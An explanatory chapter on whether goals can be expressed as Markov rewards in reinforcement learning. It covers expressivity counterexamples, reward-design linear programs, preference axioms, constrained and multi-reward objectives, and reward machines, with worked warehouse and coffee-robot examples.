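So far the warehouse owner has known to reward profit. A designer often starts with only an idea of how the agent should behave, or of which outcomes are better than others. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that a suitable reward always exists. According to this reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Much of the field takes the hypothesis for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among three dogmas that have shaped the subject.

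The hypothesis is easy to prove when the goal is a single deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*). For example, the owner could reward the manager this way for ordering 2 items when the stock is 0 and ordering nothing otherwise. But an owner who can write that reward already knows which policy to use, and the reward treats all mistakes as equally bad. The harder cases are those where several policies are acceptable, or where the designer cares how bad the unacceptable ones are.

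### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate two jobs that designers tend to run together. A designer, Alice, first decides what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do. She then looks for a reward function that gets Bob to do it. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have the highest possible value from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower value.
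- **An ordering of policies.** In a grid with a goal and a fire, standing still forever and walking into the fire both fail to reach the goal, but the fire is worse. Alice can rank the two, and she can leave other pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of N states and actions, and their discounted returns must follow her ranking. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

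A looser version of the set lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy.

The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. The environment is finite, and all of it is fixed, including the discount factor.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

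Suppose the warehouse owner can buy from two suppliers who charge the same and deliver equally fast. To keep both in business, the owner wants the manager to use one supplier when the stock is 0 and the other when it is 1, but doesn't mind which supplier is used at which level. This is a version of Abel and colleagues' main counterexample, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states.

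The manager always fills the warehouse, so the only choice is which supplier to use. Let V12 be the value of using supplier 1 at stock 0 and supplier 2 at stock 1, and define V11, V21 and V22 in the same way. The warehouse starts empty and γ is 0.95. The expected discounted number of mornings is 5.75 at stock 0, 9.5 at stock 1 and 4.75 at stock 2. The first morning counts as 1, and the later mornings add up to 19 after discounting, divided among the three stock levels in the proportions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These numbers don't depend on the supplier, because the probabilities of the next stock level are the same for both.

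Let x₁ and x₂ be the average rewards for using each supplier at stock 0, and y₁ and y₂ the same at stock 1. If c is the contribution from mornings with 2 items, when the manager orders nothing, then

V_ij = 5.75x_i + 9.5y_j + c.

Adding the values in pairs gives

V12 + V21 = 5.75(x₁ + x₂) + 9.5(y₁ + y₂) + 2c = V11 + V22.

If policies 12 and 21 both have the highest value V*, then V11 and V22 add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both equal V*, and the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. The looser version also fails, because if V12 and V21 each exceeded both V11 and V22, their sum would be larger than V11 + V22.

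The table shows what happens if the owner pays 1 for every order from supplier 2 and counts nothing else.

| Supplier at stock 0 | Supplier at stock 1 | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 5.75 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 15.25 | no |

Adding the next state to the reward doesn't help, because x and y are already averages over next states. A different discount factor changes the weights 5.75 and 9.5 but leaves the two sums equal. The sums might differ if one supplier were slower, but Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the transition probabilities. They also give a more familiar example, in which a robot must keep moving in one direction across a grid, any direction is allowed, and the state is only the robot's position.

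The 2021 paper proves that, for each of the three kinds of task, "there exist" pairs of an environment and a task for which no Markov reward works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result informally as the claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. That claim is stronger than the theorem, and it isn't true. In an environment with a single state, a policy is just a choice of action, and the designer can express any set of acceptable policies by assigning a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest.

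Abel and colleagues' other counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the warehouse starts empty and the owner wants the manager never to order, even with 1 item in stock. No reward can make this manager better than one who would order only with 1 item in stock. Neither orders when the warehouse is empty, so the stock stays at 0 and both have the same value from the start. This problem goes away if the warehouse sometimes starts with 1 item, however rarely.

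### Finding a reward with a linear program

When a suitable reward does exist, an algorithm can find it. The method rests on the fact that the value of a policy is linear in the reward:

V_π = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a),

where ρ_π(s,a) is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The 5.75 and 9.5 above are examples. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, these numbers are fixed and the rewards are the only unknowns. A linear program, which is a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then search for the rewards.

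For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has five steps:

1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call this list the fringe.
2. Calculate ρ for each acceptable policy and each policy in the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require each policy in the fringe to be worse by at least ε.
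5. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

The rewards need upper and lower limits, since otherwise doubling them all would double ε.

In the supplier task, policies 11 and 22 make up the fringe. Measuring all values relative to V11 gives V11 = 0. Let v be the shared value of 12 and 21. Since V11 + V22 must equal V12 + V21, V22 = 2v. Keeping 11 below the acceptable policies requires ε ≤ v, and keeping 22 below them requires ε ≤ −v. The largest ε that satisfies both is 0, at v = 0, so the program reports that no reward exists.

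If the owner instead wants supplier 1 every time, the only acceptable policy is 11, and the fringe consists of 12 and 21. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 0, the program can assign a reward of −1 to every order from supplier 2. Policy 21 then has a value of −5.75 and policy 12 has a value of −9.5, so ε is 5.75. Policy 22 doesn't appear in any constraint, but its value of −15.25 is lower still.

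Checking the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. A path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one has to pass through the fringe, so if the fringe is worse than every acceptable policy, the policies earlier on such a path are worse too. This saves a lot of work, since with 4 states and 3 actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but only 8 differ from any given policy in exactly one state.

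If every acceptable policy reaches every state, the same reasoning gives a quick check by hand. For each state, the designer lists the actions that acceptable policies take there. A reward exists exactly when every combination of the listed actions is also acceptable. The designer can then set the reward to 1 for listed actions and 0 for all others. The supplier task fails because both suppliers are on both lists but two of the four combinations are unacceptable.

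For an ordering of policies, the linear program has one constraint for each comparison that Alice makes. An ordering of trajectories is simpler still, because each trajectory's return is a sum of unknown rewards multiplied by known discounts. In all three cases the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes the list of policies or comparisons, which can be enormous. For example, in a warehouse with hundreds of stock levels, a huge number of policies satisfy a short instruction such as "never order when the warehouse is full".

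This efficient method also works only if the designer can choose reward values freely. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward can produce a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### How often the test fails

Abel and colleagues ran the linear program on random tasks in small environments, most of them with 4 states, 3 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

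In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be written as a Markov reward. More tasks passed under the looser version of the test, which lets acceptable policies differ in value. A smaller share passed as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike.

The experiment shows that failures aren't confined to specially built examples, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often a real designer will encounter one. People rarely choose acceptable policies at random. Two policies drawn at random from the 81 available differ in exactly one state only a tenth of the time, and a pair that differs in more states has the same problem as the supplier task. An owner who accepts two policies usually has a reason that also applies to policies that mix their choices.

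A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed by the linear program. It used a well-known 4-by-3 grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. On 35% of moves, the agent slips sideways from the direction it chose. Alice accepts only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under either one, an agent next to the fire chooses a direction from which no slip can land it in the fire, and it relies on slips to make progress.

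Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning on the designed reward and on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each of the 50 runs lasted 250 episodes of 10 steps. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and settled slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour.

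This is a fair check that the algorithm works, but it is not evidence that designed rewards are better in general, because the designed reward contains detailed knowledge of the answer and the score measures closeness to that answer.

### One task in several environments

The linear program can search for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints. There may be no such reward, even if each environment has a suitable one. Abel and colleagues prove this with a three-state example. From the start state, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In environment X, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In environment Y, the effects are reversed.

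In X, the desired policy ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 works. In Y, the same policy ends up in state 2, which requires the opposite rewards, so no single reward function on states works for both X and Y.

The proof covers only rewards on states, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards with more arguments. In this example, a reward on states and actions that gives 1 for action 1 in state 1 and for action 2 in state 2 produces the desired policy in both environments. So if a reward on states works in a simulator but fails elsewhere, it is worth trying one that also depends on the action before giving up on using a single reward for both.

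### Starting from preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues start from outcomes instead of policies. The paper appeared at a conference in 2023, and they have since revised it and added a version of the main theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

In their account, a goal is a preference between histories of observations and actions, defined without reference to an environment. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the preference also has to rank lotteries over histories. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's at every length.

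The theorem needs five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
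- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its scale.

The four axioms are already enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises utility: u(history with the step) − u(history without it). An agent would need to remember everything to compute it. A Markov reward requires one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history. The axiom is that there is a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t, such that for all A and B the person is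 indifferent between

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B

and

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

If γ(t) = 1, both are coin tosses. One gives t followed by A, or else B; the other gives t followed by B, or else A. In both, the person goes through t half the time, and the axiom requires them not to mind which of A and B it delays. For other values of γ(t), it helps to write the axiom in terms of utility:

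u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Placing t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(t). If the owner thinks a good month is worth 100 more than a bad one, and γ(t) is 0.95 for a slow Monday, a slow Monday followed by the good month must be worth exactly 95 more than a slow Monday followed by the bad one. The same 0.95 must apply to every other pair of futures.

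The reward follows in a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history ε to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. In the axiom, let A be any history h and let B be ε. Equal preference means equal expected utility, so

[u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε)]/(1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t)u(h)]/(1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and using u(ε) = 0 gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For a history of three steps, this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted return. Conversely, any reward and discount of this form satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms are exactly the conditions under which a Markov reward can represent the preference. The reward is unique apart from its scale.

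The discount here is part of the goal and may vary from step to step, whereas Abel and colleagues treat it as part of the environment. A constant discount below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, a discount of 1 gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. Silviu Pitis had already argued in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a fixed discount can't represent every preference that seems rational. Pires and colleagues adapt the axiom to objectives that depend only on the return G and use one fixed discount γ. For a utility function u, they require some α in (0, 1] that makes E[u(γG)] − αE[u(G)] the same for every distribution of G. A utility equal to the return meets this condition with α = γ, but an exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion, doesn't meet it for any γ between 0 and 1.

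Bowling and colleagues also show how to build the reward from someone's preferences. Their program finds the utility of each step, taken once and taken twice in a row, by searching for the odds at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery over the best and worst ones. If one busy day has utility 2 and two in a row have utility 3.9, then the reward is r = 2 and the discount is γ = 3.9/2 − 1 = 0.95. The method assumes that the preferences obey the axioms, so a designer who wants to test a goal must also check other combinations.

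### When past steps rescale the future

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result for a known set of states by simpler conditions. Their memorylessness axiom requires only that the past doesn't change how a person ranks possible futures from the current state. Together with the four standard axioms, it gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to be 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom matches memorylessness if they allow discounts above 1, and matches additivity if every discount equals 1.

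The difference matters when one decision changes how much everything afterwards is worth. Suppose the owner can sell 90% of the business for 1, and the future is then worth either 10 or 5 to whoever owns the whole business. Taken alone, selling beats not selling, and 10 beats 5. But selling followed by the better future gives 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while keeping the business and getting the worse future gives 5. Combining the better option at each stage always gives the higher total when rewards are simply added, but not necessarily when there are multipliers. The owner can still rank futures without looking at the past.

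Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that when a goal depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, its utility is φ(s') − φ(s) for some function φ of the state, where s is the start state and s' is the final state. Chess and freestyle swimming have goals of this kind, but gymnastics doesn't, because judges score the athlete's movements along the way.

### Which requirement each counterexample breaks

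In the supplier task, let A be the step "stock 1, supplier 2" and B the step "stock 1, supplier 1". After an order from supplier 1 at stock 0, the owner prefers A. By temporal γ-indifference, the difference in utility between A and B after that order is γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)), so u(A) must be higher than u(B). But after an order from supplier 2 at stock 0, the owner prefers B, so u(B) must be higher than u(A), which is a contradiction. The task breaks both temporal γ-indifference and the weaker memorylessness axiom because the owner's ranking of the futures depends on the past.

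The example with the unreachable state does not contradict the axioms, because it breaks Bowling and colleagues' assumption that preferences between policies come from the histories they produce. Two managers who never order produce identical histories, so under this assumption the owner has no reason to prefer one of them. Pitis's axioms also rule out such preferences.

Risk-sensitive goals violate the fifth axiom when the best choice depends on how much reward the agent has already received. Adding the accumulated return to the state can make these goals satisfy the axiom.

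### Are goals about behaviour or outcomes?

The treatment of unreachable states reflects a wider disagreement over defining a goal as a set of policies. Bowling and colleagues object that this definition leaves the agent almost nothing to work out, because intelligence would consist of carrying out a policy someone else had already specified. They want the goal to come first, so that the agent has to discover which behaviour achieves it in its environment.

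Abel and colleagues start from the perspective of the designer, Alice, who may know far more about the environment than the agent, Bob, and may have firm views on how he should act in it. People who train agents by comparing two pieces of behaviour also express preferences about how an agent should act. Abel and Ho still interpret reward as expressing preferences over policies, and they regard Bowling and colleagues' link between policies and histories as one reasonable choice among several.

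Bowling and colleagues have the stronger argument about unreachable states. If the owner cares what the manager would do with an unexpected item because one might turn up some day, the model should not assign that event zero probability. Correcting the model makes it possible to write the task as a Markov reward. If the item really can't turn up, the preference has no effect on what happens. The disagreement hardly matters for the supplier task, which fails under both accounts.

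The linear program tests a goal in one particular environment, and the designer must know that environment's transition probabilities. The axioms apply to every history, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. If a goal satisfies them, it has a reward that works in all environments with the same observations and actions. There may still be a suitable reward for a goal that violates the axioms in one particular warehouse, if the histories that cause the conflict never occur there.

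The axioms may also be too strict for people. Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found many ways in which real choices violate them. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This defends the theorem but helps little when trying to recover a reward from that person's behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that such a reward may fit poorly unless the preferences behind it obey the axioms.

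### Constraints

Many real goals come with limits. The owner may want the highest profit as long as the manager turns away few customers on average. A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and others whose expected returns must stay above set thresholds. Szepesvári (2020) uses constrained MDPs to argue that one reward is not always enough, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

Two states, left and right, are enough for the argument. On the right, the agent can only stay, and it earns 1 under both the main reward and the limiting reward. On the left, staying earns 0 under both, while moving right earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the limiting reward. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the expected limiting reward must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, three policies compare as follows.

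| Choice on the left | Expected main reward | Expected limiting reward | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Move with probability 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| Always move | 1 | −0.6 | no |

The best allowed policy is the random one, but no single Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy. If mixing two actions is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so always moving is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

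A common approach is to merge the rewards into r₀ + λr₁, where r₀ is the main reward, r₁ is the limiting reward and λ sets a fixed penalty for using up the limit. In this example, moving from the left earns a reward of 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent therefore always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, the agent is indifferent, so the merged reward doesn't lead it to choose the right proportion.

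The problem can still be solved with a linear program that searches for the best discounted visits ρ while holding the rewards fixed, the reverse of Abel and colleagues' program. A learning agent can instead adjust λ as it trains, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári recommends changing λ faster than the policy. He reports that published methods usually do the opposite, which made the policy swing between extremes in a small simulation. Whichever changes faster, the merged reward changes during training, so it isn't one fixed reward that expresses the goal.

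Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals break the standard axioms. With the same numbers, the outcomes, written as (main reward, limiting reward), are (0, 0) for staying on the left, (1, −1) for moving and (1, 1) for starting on the right. Staying is better than moving, because moving breaks the limit. But if each is mixed equally with (1, 1), staying becomes (0.5, 0.5) and moving becomes (1, 0). Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with moving is better, which violates independence.

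Continuity fails too. A mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is better than (0, 0) if the probability of (1, 1) is at least one half and worse otherwise, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as (0, 0).

This explains why no reward exists, but it doesn't show that the owner is wrong to want the limit. The random policy is strange, though, because the best action for an agent that starts on the left depends on the odds of a start that didn't happen. The agent should always move if it had a 50% chance of starting on the right, and never move if it had no such chance. That looks irrational if the goal concerns a single run. It makes sense if the limit is a promise about an average, such as the share of all customers whom a company turns away, because good results in some cases can then offset bad ones in others. An owner who has made that kind of promise should use a constrained method instead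 of continuing to search for a single reward.

### Several rewards at once

An autonomous taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer can weigh these goals against each other, a weighted sum combines them into one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what a designer gains by keeping them separate. Each step then has a list of rewards, and a policy is acceptable if its expected return for each reward reaches a threshold.

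Two rewards, each with a minimum return, are enough to express the task of taking a different action in each state. In Miura's example, with γ = 0.9, action 1 earns 0 on both rewards, and action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The agent must get a return of at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. Always taking action 2 gives returns of 10 and −10, which misses the second threshold, while never taking it gives 0 on both and misses the first. The two policies that take a different action in each state have returns between these extremes and meet both thresholds. For the warehouse, the owner could require between 5 and 10 discounted orders from supplier 2, which allows the policies with totals of 5.75 and 9.5 but excludes those with 0 and 15.25.

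Miura explains this geometrically by treating each policy's discounted visits ρ as a point in space. One reward and one threshold divide the space with a flat boundary. This boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones only if no average of acceptable points coincides with an average of unacceptable points. In the supplier task, the point halfway between 12 and 21 is also halfway between 11 and 22, so one boundary can't work. Several boundaries can work if no unacceptable point is an average of acceptable ones. Miura proves that this condition holds for any set of deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visits, as with the unreachable state.

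The result guarantees only that the designer needs no more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, which could be a very large number, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding those rewards. The thresholds may also accept policies that nobody listed. For example, a manager who tosses a coin for every order makes about 7.6 discounted orders from supplier 2. This is well within the owner's limits, even though the manager doesn't assign one supplier to each stock level.

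Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power again comes from giving up at least one of the axioms. The supplier task can be fixed more simply while keeping a single reward. If the state also records which supplier the manager last used at the other stock level, the owner can give a reward of 1 for choosing a different supplier.

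## Rewards that depend on history

The two-supplier task needed only one extra variable in the state, the supplier last used at the other stock level. Adding variables to the state also works for many other rewards that depend on the past, such as the owner's bonus for three profitable days in a row, which the morning's stock alone doesn't determine.

According to Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove were the first to study such rewards. A non-Markovian reward decision process has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP, but its reward is a function of the whole sequence so far:

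r(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The transitions remain Markov, so the history matters only for the reward.

### Why Q-learning fails on the plain state

A common example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and then deliver it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12-by-9 grid for this task. The robot knows its position and moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine, and 0 otherwise. One successful route starts at cell (4,6), goes left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6) and goes down twice to the office at (4,4). The robot must go left on its first visit to (4,6) and down on its second, so no rule that assigns one fixed move to each cell can produce this route.

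A three-cell corridor is enough to show what Q-learning does with such a task. The coffee machine is at the left end, the office is at the right end and the robot starts in the middle. From either end it can only return to the middle. The episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee, and γ is 0.95. The best plan is left, right, right, with a return of 0.95² = 0.9025.

If the state is only the cell, Q-learning keeps one value for each move from the middle. A move to the left brings the robot back to the middle two steps later with no reward, so

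q(left) = γ² max[q(left), q(right)].

This is lower than the larger of the two values, so q(right) must be the larger one. A move to the right earns 1 if the robot has coffee and otherwise brings it back to the middle. If the robot has coffee on a fraction f of its moves to the right, then

q(right) = f + (1 − f)γ² q(right).

A robot that explores by tossing a fair coin moves right, on average, once without coffee and once with it in each episode, so f = 0.5 and the values converge to about 0.91 for right and 0.82 for left. Once the robot stops exploring and always picks the action with the higher value, it goes to the office without coffee, comes back, and repeats this forever. Its return is 0, while a robot that kept tossing the coin would have an expected return of about 0.75. More training doesn't help, because the values have already converged.

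### Adding the missing variable

The repair has four steps:

1. List the past events that can change a later reward. In the coffee task, the only one is the pickup.
2. Group the histories that have the same effect on later rewards, and give each group one memory value.
3. Add this value to the state, with a rule that updates it after each step.
4. Run an ordinary algorithm on the pair of state and memory value.

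Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies how to compress history into a memory when a person's preferences depend on that history, for problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory value if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any common next step. Haskell proves that merging histories this way gives the smallest memory from which the person's preferences can still be computed one step at a time.

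In the corridor, the memory records whether the robot has coffee. Without coffee, going left from the middle is now worth 0.9025 and going right is worth about 0.81. With coffee, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.9025. A robot that always picks the action with the higher value therefore delivers the coffee.

For the warehouse bonus, the memory value is the current number of profitable days in a row, which can be 0, 1 or 2 if the count restarts after each bonus. With three stock levels, there are 9 pairs of stock level and memory value. If the manager kept the whole history instead, there would be 102,069 possible histories after one week, starting from an empty warehouse.

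### Reward machines

A reward machine is a standard way to write down this memory and its update rule. It is a finite automaton, meaning a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events occur. In the version that Parac and colleagues use, it consists of:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀, an accepting state u_A for success and a rejecting state u_R for failures that the agent can't undo
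- a set of possible events, such as "coffee" and "office"
- a transition function δ_u(u, L), which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set L of events that have just occurred
- a reward function δ_r(u, u'), which gives the reward for moving from u to u'.

A separate labelling function turns each transition (s,a,s') in the environment into the set L.

A drawing of the coffee task has three circles in a row. The first, u₀, means "no coffee yet". An arrow marked "coffee, reward 0" leads from it to u₁, "has coffee", and an arrow marked "office, reward 1" leads from u₁ to u_A, "delivered". Any other event leaves the machine where it is. The successful route through the office produces this trace:

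| Cell | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,6) | none | u₀ | – |
| (3,6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| (4,6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| (4,5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| (4,4) | office | u_A | 1 |

The two visits to (4,6) now have different states, ((4,6), u₀) and ((4,6), u₁). The reward is Markov on these pairs, so standard algorithms apply. The grid has 108 cells and the episode ends at u_A, so the robot can act in at most 108 × 2 = 216 pairs.

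If the agent knows the machine, it can use one step to learn about every machine state. Corazza and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning, called QRM, that uses each transition (s,a,s') to update the values for each machine state with the reward the machine would have given there. When the corridor robot walks into the office without coffee, QRM also updates the value of making the same move with coffee, using the reward of 1 that move would have earned.

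The rewards a reward machine can represent depend on its labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that a reward machine can't represent even a simple reward for reaching one particular cell unless the labelling function produces an event for that cell. The symbolic machines it proposes need no separate labelling function.

### What each notation can express

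Temporal logic is often easier to write than a machine. Its formulas combine events using operators such as "eventually" and "always". LTLf is the version for finite episodes. The coffee task is "eventually coffee, and after that eventually office". *DeepDFA* (2026) uses a Minecraft-like task in which the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then reach a door, without ever touching lava. The current image shows only the item the agent is standing on, so it doesn't show which items the agent has already visited. A program can turn the formula into a machine with four states for the items visited so far, one for success and one for failure.

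LTLf can't express every task that a finite machine can. For example, no LTLf formula can express "visit the office an even number of times", but a two-state machine can. A formula is also either true or false, so the designer has to choose the size of the reward separately. Signal temporal logic can express conditions on measured quantities, such as a temperature staying below a limit for ten seconds. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combine it with reward machines.

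An ordinary reward machine attaches a fixed number to each transition, so it is poorly suited to fluctuating prices. In Corazza and colleagues' example, an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market, where the payment varies with the purity of the ore and the market price. Their stochastic reward machine attaches a probability distribution to each transition. Only the means matter to an agent that maximises expected return, so QRM can handle the noise if it is given the machine. Learning an ordinary machine from noisy rewards is harder, because either no machine fits the data or the program keeps adding states to explain the noise.

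Both kinds of machine have finitely many states, so neither can count without limit. If an agent must deliver exactly as many parcels as it collected, a machine that can count only to 10 fails when the agent collects an eleventh. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list in which the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and removes them in reverse order on the way out.

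| Notation | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf formula | coffee, then office, never lava | an even number of visits |
| Reward machine | an even number of visits | noisy payments, unlimited counting |
| Stochastic reward machine | ore sold at a fluctuating price | unlimited counting |
| Pushdown reward machine | retracing a path of any length in reverse | repeating a path of any length in the same order |
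| Machine with two or more counters | any task whose success a program can confirm | tasks beyond any program |

The extra power makes the policy larger. With four directions and a path of up to 10 moves, the stack can hold about 1.4 million different strings. But in the maze the agent needs to see only the top symbol, which has five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top k symbols are enough. The designer limits the stack's height to the length of an episode, solves the problem with the full stack and checks whether all stacks with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. If they do, the policy can ignore the symbols below. Counters have a similar problem for some tasks, where the number of combinations they must distinguish also grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

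### Learning the machine from data

A designer may know neither the reward machine nor how to detect its events. Parac and colleagues assume that the event detectors are noisy and learn the machine by inductive logic programming, which searches for short logical rules that fit a set of examples. The search minimizes the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they don't explain. Because the penalties are finite, it can leave a doubtful example unexplained instead of adding a state to the machine. Their method learns a new machine whenever the agent produces an episode that seems to contradict the current machine. In discrete and continuous environments, the resulting agents did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines and better than Recurrent PPO, a standard learning algorithm whose neural network has to learn what to remember.

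In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model to detect the events in images. Because the detector makes mistakes, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose the chance of a pickup at this step is 0.2, and the detector reports coffee in 90% of real pickups and 10% of other cases. After one report of coffee, the probability of u₁ is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The reward at each step is the change in the total reward the agent expects to have earned so far, so later evidence can cancel the reward given for a false detection. On grid navigation, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection, this method had higher success rates than earlier methods that use a vision-language model for the reward.

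*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, by Dewidar and Umili (2025), presents a method that learns the events and the machine together. A neural network assigns each image or position to a symbol, and tables of adjustable probabilities represent the machine's transitions and rewards. Training reduces the difference between predicted and observed rewards, and the agent then chooses actions based on the environment state and the estimated machine state. Over five runs per task, the method generally beat recurrent networks, with the largest advantage on tasks with items to avoid. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the experiments gave the program the true number of symbols, which a designer often won't know.

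In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the reward machine and the labels from an agent's policy and the states it visits, without seeing any rewards.

When the agent sees only observations, a reward machine that predicts every reward may still leave out something the agent needs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a house that must visit a toilet and then sit on a sofa. The toilet is behind a locked door, and the agent sees only which room it is in. A machine with two states, "visited the toilet" and "not yet", predicts every reward correctly. But it doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so the agent can't tell whether the door will open.

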